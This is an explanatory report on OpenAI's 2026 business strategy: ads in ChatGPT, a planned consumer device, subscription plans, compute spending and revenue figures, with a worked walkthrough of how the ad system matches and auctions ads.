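# OpenAI's 2026 "practical adoption" plan: ads in ChatGPT and a first consumer device

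## What OpenAI announced in January 2026

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT, a chatbot people use to ask questions, write, plan and program. It released ChatGPT in late 2022 as a "research preview". For the next three years, it earned money mostly from subscriptions and from charging other companies to use its AI models in their software. Most ChatGPT users paid nothing and saw no ads.

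On Friday 16 January 2026, OpenAI's head of applications announced that the company would test ads in ChatGPT. On Sunday, the finance chief named "practical adoption" as the company's focus for the year. On Monday, the chief global affairs officer told an audience in Davos that OpenAI's first device was on track to be unveiled in the second half of 2026. Each statement was narrower than an announcement of a single programme covering all three.

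### Friday: a test of ads

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) said the company planned to start testing ads "in the coming weeks". Fidji Simo, who wrote it, runs OpenAI's applications business and previously led the grocery-delivery company Instacart, where Simo oversaw the advertising product. The test would cover logged-in adults in the United States using the free version of ChatGPT or Go, a low-cost subscription that reached the US the same day. A labeled ad would appear below an answer when a sponsored product was relevant to the conversation. In the mock-up, an ad for a grocer's hot sauce appears below a list of Mexican dinner-party recipes. Users under 18 would see no ads, and no ad would appear near discussions of health, mental health or politics. Simo also set out five principles, including answer independence, the promise that ads do not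 influence ChatGPT's answers.

Simo wrote, "We're not launching ads yet", and the post gave no start date, advertiser prices or revenue target. The revenue figure that circulated that day came from the *Financial Times*, which cited an unnamed person close to the company and reported that OpenAI expected "low billions" of dollars from ads in 2026. Goldman (2026) repeated the figure in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*.

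OpenAI said it would "always offer a way to not see ads", including one paid tier without them. The promise does not cover every paid tier, so Go subscribers could pay and still see ads.

The test itself began on 9 February, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users.

### Sunday: "practical adoption"

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), mostly argued that revenue had grown in step with the computing capacity the company could get. Near the end, Friar named "practical adoption", the phrase that made the headlines, as the focus for 2026. Friar meant bringing the everyday use of AI by individuals, firms and countries closer to what the technology can already do, and saw the opportunity "especially in health, science, and enterprise".

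That list includes neither ads nor a consumer device. Friar did defend advertising earlier in the post, arguing that what OpenAI charges should rise with the value customers get. Subscriptions and usage-based pricing for developers fit that rule. Friar argued that ads do too, because "when people are close to a decision, relevant options have real value", provided that the ads are useful and clearly labeled. The post does not mention a consumer device. The closest passage is about agents, software that runs continuously and carries out tasks across other programs, and agents need no new hardware.

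Friar described "a free ad- and commerce-supported tier" as something OpenAI operates "today", but the first test of ads was still three weeks away, and Simo had written two days earlier that ads were not launching yet. The most likely explanation is that Friar was describing the planned business model, which included ads.

### Monday: a device, "most likely"

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the third statement in an interview at Axios's venue in Davos during the World Economic Forum. Axios's *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* was the first report of it. Lehane said OpenAI was "on track" to unveil the device in the second half of the year, listed "devices" among the company's big things to come, and expected to have news "much later in the year". He would not say whether the device was a pin, an earpiece or something else.

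Lehane also did not commit to selling the device in 2026. He hedged even on the unveiling, saying the latter part of the year was "most likely" but "we will see how things advance."

News coverage soon blurred the distinction between unveiling the device and releasing it. Four days later, Axios' *OpenAI's "secret" new device is coming. Here's what we know so far* (2026) described the device as "scheduled to be released" in the second half of the year. Quartz kept the word "unveil" but attached "most likely" to a release date. A company can show a product long before anyone can buy it, so readers of the later reports would have expected more than Lehane had offered.

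The schedule also dated from 2025. OpenAI agreed in May of that year to buy io, the hardware company co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, and a promotional video from that time included plans to share the work "next year". Lehane confirmed that this target still stood. Fortune (2026) reported in mid-July 2026 that the device still had no release date.

### Three statements, one agenda?

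Simo's post doesn't mention a device or use the phrase "practical adoption". Friar's post mentions ads but not a device. The first reports of Lehane's remarks don't mention ads. Quartz covered Lehane and Friar in one article, linked by the word "Separately", and their statements do seem to have been largely separate.

The "agenda" is an inference from three statements by three executives, none of whom presented it as a single plan. The inference is reasonable, since ads could pay for wider free use, a device could make use more frequent, and "practical adoption" is broad enough to cover both. But OpenAI did not state this connection in January, so anyone who claims it has to argue for it.

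### The plans, and who sees ads

Under the ad programme, whether users see ads depends on their ChatGPT plan. The prices below are monthly US prices from January 2026. The consumer prices come from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026), and the Business price comes from Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Go, ad tests*.

| Plan | Price per month | Ads | What it offered in January 2026 |
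|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Yes | Basic access with usage limits |
| Go | $8 | Yes | Ten times the free plan's messages, uploads and images; longer memory |
| Plus | $20 | No | More advanced reasoning models and Codex, a coding agent |
| Pro | $200 | No | The most powerful model and early previews of new features |
| Business | $25 | No | A plan for smaller companies |
| Enterprise | Varies | No | A plan for large organizations |

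OpenAI launched Go in India in August 2025. Willison (2026) noted in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* that OpenAI listed it there at ₹399 a month. Go then spread to 170 more countries before the American launch. Pro has changed since January, and OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists versions at $100, $200 and $500. Accounts for educational institutions carry no ads either.

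People on the free plan can turn ads off without paying, but they then get fewer messages and lose some tools, such as image generation. Go subscribers, who pay $8 a month, do not have this option. To avoid ads, they must either upgrade to Plus for another $12 a month or return to the free plan and accept the same limits.

### Counting users and revenue

Two measures come up constantly in discussion of OpenAI's business, and both invite misreading.

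*Weekly active users* are the people who use a product at least once in a given week. In January, Friar wrote only that the figure was at an all-time high. PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication, gave a figure of 800 million for October 2025. The number passed 900 million in February 2026, and by the autumn OpenAI was claiming 1.2 billion.

These figures are not exact counts of people. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) drew attention to a footnote in a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers. The study counted logged-in users by account and logged-out visitors by cookies, the small files a website leaves in a browser. A person with both a work account and a private one counts twice, as does someone who opens ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large the overlap is, or whether the company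 still counts this way.

The weekly figure also includes people who don't see ads. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reported more than 100 million paying subscribers in December 2026, about one weekly user in twelve. Subtracting them from the weekly figure would not give the ad audience, because Go subscribers see ads and minors on the free plan don't. OpenAI has not published how many subscribers each plan has.

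*Annualized revenue*, or run rate, is revenue over a short recent period scaled up to a year. Suppose a company takes in $1 million in January and its monthly revenue rises by $100,000 each month, reaching $2.1 million in December. Its annualized revenue at the end of the year is twelve times December's revenue, or $25.2 million, but it took in only $18.6 million over the year. A growing company's annualized revenue is always higher than its revenue over the past year, and faster growth widens the gap.

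Friar's post puts OpenAI's 2025 "ARR", usually short for annual recurring revenue, at more than $20 billion. Quartz called the figure a run rate. Friar did not explain the calculation. If the figure is December's revenue multiplied by 12, OpenAI took in roughly $1.7 billion that month, and its revenue for the whole of 2025 was well below $20 billion.

### From "last resort" to a test

The January announcement drew attention partly because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken so sharply against advertising. His widely quoted "last resort" remark comes from a conversation with the investor Patrick Chung in Harvard's Memorial Church on 1 May 2024. The description of the recording at starthere.co gives that date and place, and Josephy and Ravi, who covered the event for the *Harvard Crimson*, confirm both. Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026)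 instead dates the remark to October 2024, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It ‘Last Resort’* (2024) called it "recent" that December.

SmarterX, an AI education company, quotes Altman's remarks most fully. He said he was personally biased against ads ("I hate ads") but granted that they had given the early internet a business model. He objected that they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives with the company providing the service" and called combining them with AI "sort of uniquely unsettling". He said, "I kind of think of ads as a last resort for us."

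OpenAI kept advertising open as a last resort. In December 2024 Friar indicated that ads were a possibility but said the company had no active plans for them. By October 2025 Altman sounded more favorable. Search Engine Land reported that he said he loved Instagram's ads and thought there was probably "some cool ad product" that would be a net gain for users. In an interview at that month's Progress Conference, he expected OpenAI to try ads at some point but added, "I do not think it is our biggest revenue opportunity." OpenAI was already preparing: it had posted a job in September for an engineer to build marketing systems, and Simo was reportedly interviewing candidates to lead an ads team.

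Then the company put the work off. On 1 December 2025 Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red", the highest of OpenAI's three internal levels of urgency. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT at the expense of other projects. The pressure came largely from Google, whose Gemini 3 model had appeared two weeks earlier and beaten OpenAI's models on industry tests. Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user. The Associated Press (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the delayed projects were advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

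PPC Land printed the advertising analyst Debra Aho Williamson's conclusion that the leaked memo postponing ads confirmed they were coming, which OpenAI had never officially said. The delay was short, with Simo's post coming less than seven weeks after the memo and the first test ten weeks after it. By mid-January, health was first on Friar's list of opportunities, though health agents had been among the delayed projects.

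When ChatGPT's lead looked shaky, Altman was willing to delay advertising, a new source of income, to protect the product. But OpenAI could not easily delay it for long. Fortune (2025) listed advertising among the major sources of revenue the company was relying on to reach its goal of breaking even by 2030.

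## How OpenAI's business is meant to pay for its computing

ChatGPT is expensive to build and run. In January, Friar explained how OpenAI expects to pay for it. The company buys compute, the computing capacity that trains its models and runs them for users. With more compute, its researchers build more capable models, which lead to better products that attract more users. Some of those users pay, and OpenAI spends the money on more compute. Friar called this loop a flywheel and gave three years of figures to support it. The last column below shows revenue divided by compute.

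| Year | Compute (gigawatts) | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

OpenAI's computing capacity and revenue both grew about tenfold in two years. The company had about $10 billion of annualized revenue for each gigawatt of capacity. A gigawatt is roughly the electrical output of one large nuclear reactor.

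The match may be less close than it looks because the figures are rounded. The 0.2 gigawatts for 2023 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, which would put that year's ratio between $8 billion and $13 billion per gigawatt. The revenue column also shows run rates rather than actual revenue. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, which the *Financial Times* verified. They show actual revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025. That gives a ratio of $6 billion to $7 billion per gigawatt, which is still fairly steady but a third lower.

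### Does compute drive sales?

Friar wrote that OpenAI's ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute", and that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. On this view, the demand already exists and a shortage of chips limits sales.

The figures would look the same if growing sales led OpenAI to buy more compute, rather than the other way around. This seems to happen, since Friar says OpenAI commits capital "in tranches against real demand signals". A company that spends this way will see compute and revenue rise together even if it never runs short of chips. Enthusiastic investors could also have driven both by funding data centers and sales at the same time. Three yearly data points can't separate these explanations, because any two quantities that triple every year keep a constant ratio, whatever the cause.

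Some evidence from 2025 supports both directions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which relayed a report on internal financial documents, demand for ChatGPT and for OpenAI's developer service exceeded expectations, and the company had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice. So OpenAI ran short of compute, as Friar claimed, but it bought more because demand had already grown. A better test would be a data center that opened late for reasons unrelated to demand, such as a construction problem. If sales slowed until it opened, that would show that compute was limiting them.

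In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), who work with Epoch AI, a research group that discloses commercial ties to OpenAI, estimate that about 40% of the compute in Friar's table served customers. The rest went to research, which should bring in revenue only when a later model comes out. If the loop works as Friar described, much of the effect of 2025's compute should show up in the revenue of 2026 and after, so a match between compute and revenue in the same year is little evidence either way about that delayed effect.

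The last step, using revenue to pay for compute, is the weakest. According to Zitron's figures, OpenAI's research and development alone cost $19.18 billion in 2025, more than its entire revenue, and investors covered the difference.

Sevilla and colleagues looked for the same gap in a single generation of models. They counted everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025, and estimated about $6 billion of revenue and $4 billion of running costs, leaving a gross profit of about $2 billion. In the four months before GPT-5's release, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development. They acknowledge that the choice of four months is somewhat arbitrary, and some of that research will also have helped later models. Still, the gross profit from GPT-5's months as the main model did not cover the research and development spending just before its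 release, let alone pay for a larger successor. OpenAI can keep funding this cycle with borrowed or invested money, but only while investors expect revenue to catch up. The Decoder reported that OpenAI did not expect to bring in more cash than it spends until 2030.

### What free users cost

Unlike most software, which costs almost nothing to provide to one more person, ChatGPT needs chips to do new computation for every answer. This computation is called inference, and OpenAI pays for it even when the user pays nothing.

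Most ChatGPT users don't pay. In January 2026 The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* put the paying share at about one in twenty. In February OpenAI claimed more than 50 million consumer subscribers, and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a short Chinese news item, gave that month's business figure as more than 9 million paying users. Together that makes about 59 million payers, or 6.5% of weekly users. By December the total had grown by about 70% in nine months to 100 million, a little over 8% of weekly users. News coverage described this as a doubling since February, but as Faisal pointed out, the February number it used covered only consumer plans.

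Sevilla and colleagues give the best available estimate of what free users cost OpenAI. The company reportedly spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, including about $4.5 billion on paying users, which leaves about $4 billion for free users. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note for the data firm PitchBook, gives a lower estimate of $2.9 billion.

Weekly users rose from about 400 million early in 2025 to about 900 million at the end, so the $4 billion cost works out at only about $6 per free user for the year. But if one user in twenty pays, each payer has 19 free users to support, at a cost of about $115 a year, which is more than the $96 that a year of Go costs in the US. At December's share of one in twelve, and with the same cost per user, that falls to about $66. Business customers and developers also contribute, so subscribers don't cover the full cost, but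 the cost per payer helps explain why OpenAI wants either more payers or someone else to pay.

Free use also explains why reports of OpenAI's profit margins seem to conflict. Fortune (2025) cited a report that the company's "compute margin", which subtracts only the cost of running models for paying users, had improved that year. Meanwhile, OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%, against a target of 46%, according to The Decoder. Figures from Sevilla and colleagues show roughly the same gap. OpenAI kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the $4.5 billion spent on paying users, and about 35 cents after the cost of free users as well.

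Some of the computing cost may fall outside "cost of revenue", where readers of the accounts would expect it. Zitron reported a 2025 cost of revenue of $7.5 billion, less than the estimated inference bill. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI counts some free use as sales and marketing, on the reasoning that the free product is its main form of advertising. Sales and marketing spending rose from $1.11 billion in 2024 to $5.73 billion in 2025, which is consistent with their suspicion but doesn't prove it.

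The cost of producing each answer is falling. In June 2026 The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the discussions, reported that OpenAI engineers had found a way to more than halve the cost of inference. With the new techniques, a couple of hundred graphics chips were at one point enough to serve everyone using ChatGPT without an account, partly because OpenAI tightly limits such use. At the end of July the company cut the price developers pay for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, by 80%.

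OpenAI has put at least part of the savings into more free use. From 10 August, free users could send unlimited text messages with Luna as the default model, according to *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (数码速览, 2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina. Total spending on inference is still rising, from $8.4 billion in 2025 to a projected $14.1 billion in 2026, according to Sacra, an investment research site.

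### Go, ads and commissions

To recover the cost of serving people who won't pay $20 a month, OpenAI has tried a cheaper subscription, advertising, and a commission on their purchases.

The Go plan is cheaper. If a Go subscriber used ten times as much inference as the average free user, in line with the plan's original message allowance, serving them would cost OpenAI about $60 a year at 2025 rates. The American price would comfortably cover that. In India, where Go costs about $5 a month, OpenAI would roughly break even before taxes and payment fees. Go subscribers also see ads, so OpenAI can earn both subscription and advertising revenue from them. But the August change must have made the plan less appealing, since a larger message allowance was one of the main reasons to buy it.

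Rolfes is much more pessimistic about subscriptions, and calculated that OpenAI needs about $80 a month per subscriber to break even, four times the price of Plus. Rolfes divided all of the company's spending, including research and free use, among 55 million subscribers, so the figure does not show that OpenAI loses money each time a Plus subscriber asks a question.

OpenAI is also giving people more reasons to choose the more expensive plans. In December it extended "dots", assistants that take on continuing tasks and act before the user asks, to Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists only Plus and higher plans, which excludes both plans that carry ads.

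Advertising brings in revenue from someone other than the user. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) described the planned test as part of an effort to diversify revenue before a possible stock market listing and to offset costs. The main obstacle is that almost 90% of users, according to The Decoder, live outside the United States and Canada. Advertisers pay far less to reach most of those users, but an answer costs about the same to produce wherever the user lives. Pinterest, a site for collecting images and ideas, earned $7.64 per American user and 21 cents per user in much of the rest of the world.

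OpenAI projected $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026. Rolfes argued that this would not fix the company's margins in 2026 or 2027, because it was only 11% of revenue at the first-quarter rate. But it would nearly match Rolfes's estimate of what free users cost. Paying for the free plan is the purpose OpenAI gives for the ads, and they could serve it even if research spending kept the company unprofitable. By August, ad revenue had reached an annualized $1 billion, according to Sacra, which was not yet close to covering free use.

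Commissions on shopping had the least success. OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in the US in September 2025. It let users buy products ChatGPT suggested without leaving the chat, through a payment system OpenAI had developed with Stripe. Sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy took part from the start, and OpenAI said more than a million merchants using Shopify's online-store software would follow "soon". Fortune (2025) presented the feature as a way to earn money from the many users who paid nothing.

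The merchant paid OpenAI a "small fee" on each completed purchase, and OpenAI refunded the fee if the customer returned the product. According to eWEEK's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*, OpenAI did not disclose the size of the fee and promised that taking part would not move a merchant up in ChatGPT's recommendations. The arrangement was attractive to sellers because they owed nothing unless someone bought, but it also meant OpenAI earned nothing when a user researched a product in ChatGPT and bought it elsewhere.

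Few merchants joined Instant Checkout. On 3 March 2026, Shopify's president told investors that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) conceded that the first version had not been flexible enough. Merchants would instead use their own checkouts, and OpenAI would concentrate on helping people find and compare products. Walmart, for example, opened an app inside ChatGPT with its own accounts and payment system.

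TechInformed found that OpenAI's documentation still offered Instant Checkout to approved partners. But the announcement mentioned no fee for sending shoppers to a merchant's own site, so the change left OpenAI without a clear way to earn from most of the purchases it influenced. In January Friar had described the free plan as supported by ads and commerce, but by spring it depended mostly on ads. Buying through AI was still rare at the end of the year, accounting for less than 1% of Black Friday payments according to 송 (2026), in *챗GPT 유료 구독자 1억 명 넘었지만…Dots 문자 대화는 프로 요금제 전용*.

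### How much compute OpenAI has promised to buy

In 2025 OpenAI announced a series of enormous deals for chips and data centers. News reports usually put the total at about $1.4 trillion. The investor Tunguz counted $1.15 trillion from seven suppliers, to be spent between 2025 and 2035:

| Supplier | What it provides | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Custom chips | $350 billion |
| Oracle | Cloud computing | $300 billion |
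| Microsoft | Cloud computing | $250 billion |
| Nvidia | Chips | $100 billion |
| AMD | Chips | $90 billion |
| Amazon | Cloud computing | $38 billion |
| CoreWeave | Cloud computing | $22 billion |

In early 2026 OpenAI's headline figure for computing fell from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion. Most of the apparent cut could be a change in the period counted, since the $1.4 trillion covered eight years and the $600 billion runs only to 2030. Tunguz's estimates of the payments due up to 2030 add up to about $650 billion. The Decoder reported a similar internal OpenAI forecast of $665 billion for training and running models through 2030. Rolfes gives that $665 billion as the company's total cash burn, which seems to be a mistake, since the yearly burn forecasts in The Decoder's article add up to about $218 billion for 2026 to 2029. OpenAI did drop a planned expansion of its data center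 site in Abilene, Texas, and AI Productivity's *OpenAI Cancels Stargate Expansion, Pivots to Cloud Leasing Ahead of IPO* called the lower figure a strategic retreat.

More recent totals depend heavily on what they include. In June 2026 Rolfes put OpenAI's obligations at about $1.2 trillion and noted that some of the figures overlap. In November AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counted $730.4 billion of signed contracts at face value, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The count can't include Broadcom's $350 billion in full, because AIStockWire ranks Oracle and Microsoft as the largest suppliers. Because the totals count different things, the changes between them don't show that OpenAI cancelled half its plans and then restored some. About $730 billion is the best current figure for signed contracts,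 and about $1.2 trillion includes looser agreements.

Rolfes projects that OpenAI's committed spending on compute will rise from $15 billion in 2026 to $80 billion in 2028, while Tunguz projects $112 billion in 2028. Both projections rest on assumptions and look low for 2026, because OpenAI expected to spend $32 billion on training alone that year. Rolfes warned that the commitments would exceed revenue in 2028, but compared them with a $62 billion revenue forecast that The Decoder gives for 2027.

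OpenAI has kept signing computing deals. In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a company owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The campus's capacity is more than five times all the compute OpenAI had in 2025. At Friar's ratio, the campus would need to bring in about $100 billion a year once it was full. A November deal with the cloud company TensorWave added 457 megawatts of AMD chips over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

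### A light balance sheet?

In January, Friar responded to worries about these sums by saying that OpenAI kept its balance sheet light through "partnering rather than owning". She said it would also write flexible contracts and release money in stages as demand appeared.

OpenAI's accounts showed just over $50 billion of assets at the end of 2025, almost half of it cash, according to Zitron, so it could not have owned hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of data centers. But a company that rents computing capacity can still owe a great deal. A ten-year contract commits its future revenue much as a loan does, unless it can leave the contract early.

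Friar revised some of the argument on 31 July in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026). The article kept the loop but left out the figures for gigawatts and revenue. It emphasized getting more out of each chip more than before, and reported that one of OpenAI's own models had helped cut the cost of serving users by 20%. If such gains continue, $10 billion per gigawatt will stop being a useful guide, because the same power will support more customers. Friar also listed private capital and commercial partnerships alongside product revenue as sources of funding, which describes OpenAI's finances more accurately than a loop in which revenue pays for everything.

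OpenAI's description of its approach to ownership changed from "partnering rather than owning" to "own, partner, or buy", and it no longer mentioned a light balance sheet. By November, OpenAI was making promises to communities near the future US campuses it "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026).

OpenAI has kept its commitment to staged spending. Friar wrote in July that technical and commercial milestones help determine when projects go ahead, and the cancelled expansion in Abilene shows that OpenAI can abandon at least some plans. Outsiders can't tell how free it is to leave contracts it has already signed. Anthropic, a rival AI company, had to disclose its contract terms because it filed to sell shares to the public, and AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. OpenAI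 has made no such filing, and most of its contracts have no published cancellation terms.

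## How ChatGPT chooses and shows an ad

Suppose a parent in Chicago asks ChatGPT to help plan a week in Lisbon with two small children. Several messages later, a labeled ad for family apartments appears under one of the answers. The example is fictional, but the steps from message to ad match what OpenAI has disclosed about its system.

### Which accounts see ads

The parent must be logged in and on the Free or Go plan. A free user who has turned ads off won't see one.

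The parent must also be an adult, as far as OpenAI can tell. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the February post that opened the test, excluded accounts whose users say they are under 18 and accounts that OpenAI predicts belong to minors. OpenAI's current guide for advertisers says age prediction applies "where available". Where it isn't available, a teenager who gives a false age could presumably see ads.

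Location now excludes far fewer people from seeing ads than it did in February, when ads ran only in the United States. OpenAI announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and by 11 August it had added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) said ads would launch in 31 European countries in the last week of August. By October the programme reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

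### Which conversations can carry them

OpenAI excluded health and politics as part of a wider ban on "sensitive or regulated topics". Top Growth Marketing's *How ChatGPT Ads Work*, a marketing blog's guide from about May, also listed self-harm and child safety. According to the guide, ads did not appear at that time in temporary chats, in OpenAI's Atlas browser or after ChatGPT generated an image.

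By October OpenAI was describing the rule more broadly. Its software assesses whether a conversation is appropriate for ads at all, to avoid "emotionally vulnerable, sensitive, or otherwise unsuitable contexts", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a summary of an OpenAI post. That could include a conversation about a divorce, which isn't clearly about health or politics.

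The broader wording also makes the boundary harder to predict. If the parent asks which travel-sickness pills suit a four-year-old, the conversation is about both health and a holiday. The advertiser guide doesn't explain how the software treats mixed conversations like this, and it defers to OpenAI's separate Ads Policies on which contexts are excluded.

These exclusions apply to conversations, so health-related companies can still advertise. The October post cited results from WeightWatchers and Dose, a wellness brand. A weight-loss ad might therefore appear beside a chat about recipes even if it could not appear beside one about obesity.

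Some advertisers can also use a tool called Negative Phrases to keep their ads away from particular subjects. An airline might use it to avoid conversations about plane crashes. OpenAI was developing pilot evaluations of its safeguards with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, two companies that check where ads appear.

### From a conversation to a list of candidates

A search engine can match ads to the words someone types, but the latest message in a chat may mean little on its own. If the parent writes, "What about the one near the beach?", only the earlier messages show that "the one" is a neighborhood and that two children are coming.

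In October, OpenAI published a technical account of how its system chooses and shows ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that acts as an "orchestrator" and interprets what a user wants over several turns. EconoTimes lists the individual steps.

The system first turns the conversation's context into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An ad for "child-friendly stays in Portugal" can therefore match the parent's conversation even if they share few words. Comparing the conversation with every ad would be slow, so the system uses an approximate-neighbor index, which quickly finds most of the closest matches but may miss a few.

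A language model that OpenAI has trained further for this purpose then interprets the chat and nominates ads. This can correct mistakes from the first step, where a search for Lisbon might return a tour of the city's bars for someone traveling with small children.

Advertisers influence the matching through what they write. The system considers an ad's title, text and linked page, along with "context hints", in which the advertiser describes the conversations, topics or keywords that suit its product. The apartment company could describe families planning a city break, for example. Hints are not exact-match keywords and don't guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation, so the company could not buy the word "Lisbon".

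The system then checks whether each candidate ad is eligible, how relevant it is, and how much engagement it is likely to get. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, remove duplicates, and manage budgets and pacing (spreading an advertiser's spending over time). An ad that closely matches the conversation can still be dropped because the advertiser has used up its budget.

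### The auction

OpenAI's guide for advertisers calls the final contest a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Each advertiser sets a maximum bid, and the system ranks ads by bid and relevance together. In a second-price auction, the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up, usually less than its maximum bid.

In this example with invented numbers, three companies bid for clicks. Each ad's expected clicks per thousand showings stand in for its relevance, and its score is the bid multiplied by those expected clicks.

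| Advertiser | Maximum bid per click | Expected clicks per 1,000 showings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family apartments | $3 | 8 | 24 |
| City hotel | $5 | 4 | 20 |
| Luggage shop | $4 | 2 | 8 |

The apartment company wins with the lowest bid. It could have matched the hotel's score of 20 by bidding $2.50, since 8 × $2.50 = $20, so it pays about $2.50 per click. With only four expected clicks, the hotel would have had to bid more than $6 to win.

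Weighting by relevance can also earn OpenAI more money. The apartment ad would bring in about $20 per thousand showings, from eight clicks at $2.50. If the highest bid won regardless of relevance, OpenAI would get $16, from four clicks on the hotel ad at the next-highest bid of $4. Weighting by relevance brings in more here because "relevant" in this example means "likely to get a click".

OpenAI has not published how it measures relevance or how it weighs relevance against the bid. EconoTimes lists relevance and engagement as separate checks, so expected clicks are probably only part of the calculation. OpenAI also hasn't published whether the auction has a minimum price, how poor a match must be before the system shows no ad, or how it compares bids for views with bids for clicks. The guide describes the aim as maximizing value for both advertisers and users, but gives no measure of value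 to users.

These gaps matter because OpenAI's first explanation to users didn't mention money. In February it said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. In the example auction, a hotel's $6.50 bid would beat the more relevant apartments. Without the formula, outsiders can't work out how often a less relevant ad wins.

The summaries of the October account also seem to disagree about who runs the auction. Osmundson says the language model does, while EconoTimes reports that an auction tool, not the model, sets the placement and price. Both can be true if the model calls the auction as a tool, much as ChatGPT can call a calculator. The model would then influence which ads enter the auction but would not set the price.

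### The box under the answer

Before the apartment ad appears, the system checks it once more and can suppress it if it is inappropriate or arrives too late to display. The ad has the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short text, an image and a link. OpenAI labels it as sponsored and separates it visually from the answer. A different language model, not the advertiser, writes a neutral introduction for each placement.

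The ad system's models, code and services are separate from those that write the answer. If the ad system fails, ChatGPT still answers without delay. OpenAI's promise of answer independence depends partly on this separation.

The ad system does not seem to wait for ChatGPT to finish its answer. AI Beat (2026) summarized an outside analysis of the data that ChatGPT sends to a user's browser, which found that ads arrive in the same stream as the answer, between pieces of text, while the model is still writing. Top Growth Marketing instead described the answer as coming first, with the ad system deciding afterward whether to add something below it. OpenAI's October account is consistent with the analysis, since an ad could hardly arrive too late if the system always waited for the answer. The shared stream doesn't mean that the two systems share anything else, because separate programs can send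 their output through one connection.

### Past chats, memory and the user's controls

The system always uses the current conversation to choose an ad. If ads personalization is on, it can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory (what it has stored about the user from earlier conversations), and the ads the user has clicked or hidden. A parent who asked about strollers last month might see a different Lisbon ad from someone who asked about surfing. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), whether the system uses this wider context depends on the user's country as well as their settings.

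Users can dismiss an ad, send feedback on it and find out why they saw it. A history page lists the ads they have seen, and they can delete their ad data with one tap. One setting controls all ad personalization, and another controls whether ads can draw on past chats and memory. Users who turn personalization off still see ads. In the parent's case, these would be chosen to fit the Lisbon conversation.

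Advertisers can also upload information about their own customers. OpenAI published terms for the upload tools in June, and by the end of August its list of advertising features included "custom audiences". The apartment company might upload a list of past guests to reach them again. So an ad can depend partly on what someone has done outside ChatGPT, which the original description of the test did not mention.

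### What advertisers receive, and what they send back

OpenAI gives advertisers totals: how often an ad appeared, how many clicks it got, what it cost and how many purchases or other results followed. Advertisers do not get users' chats, chat history, memories or personal details.

A company can still learn something about someone who clicks its ad. The link can carry tracking parameters, short labels in the web address that show the visit came from a ChatGPT ad. If the parent then books an apartment, the company can connect their name and email address to that visit. It may also guess what the conversation was about, because it wrote the ad for families planning a city break.

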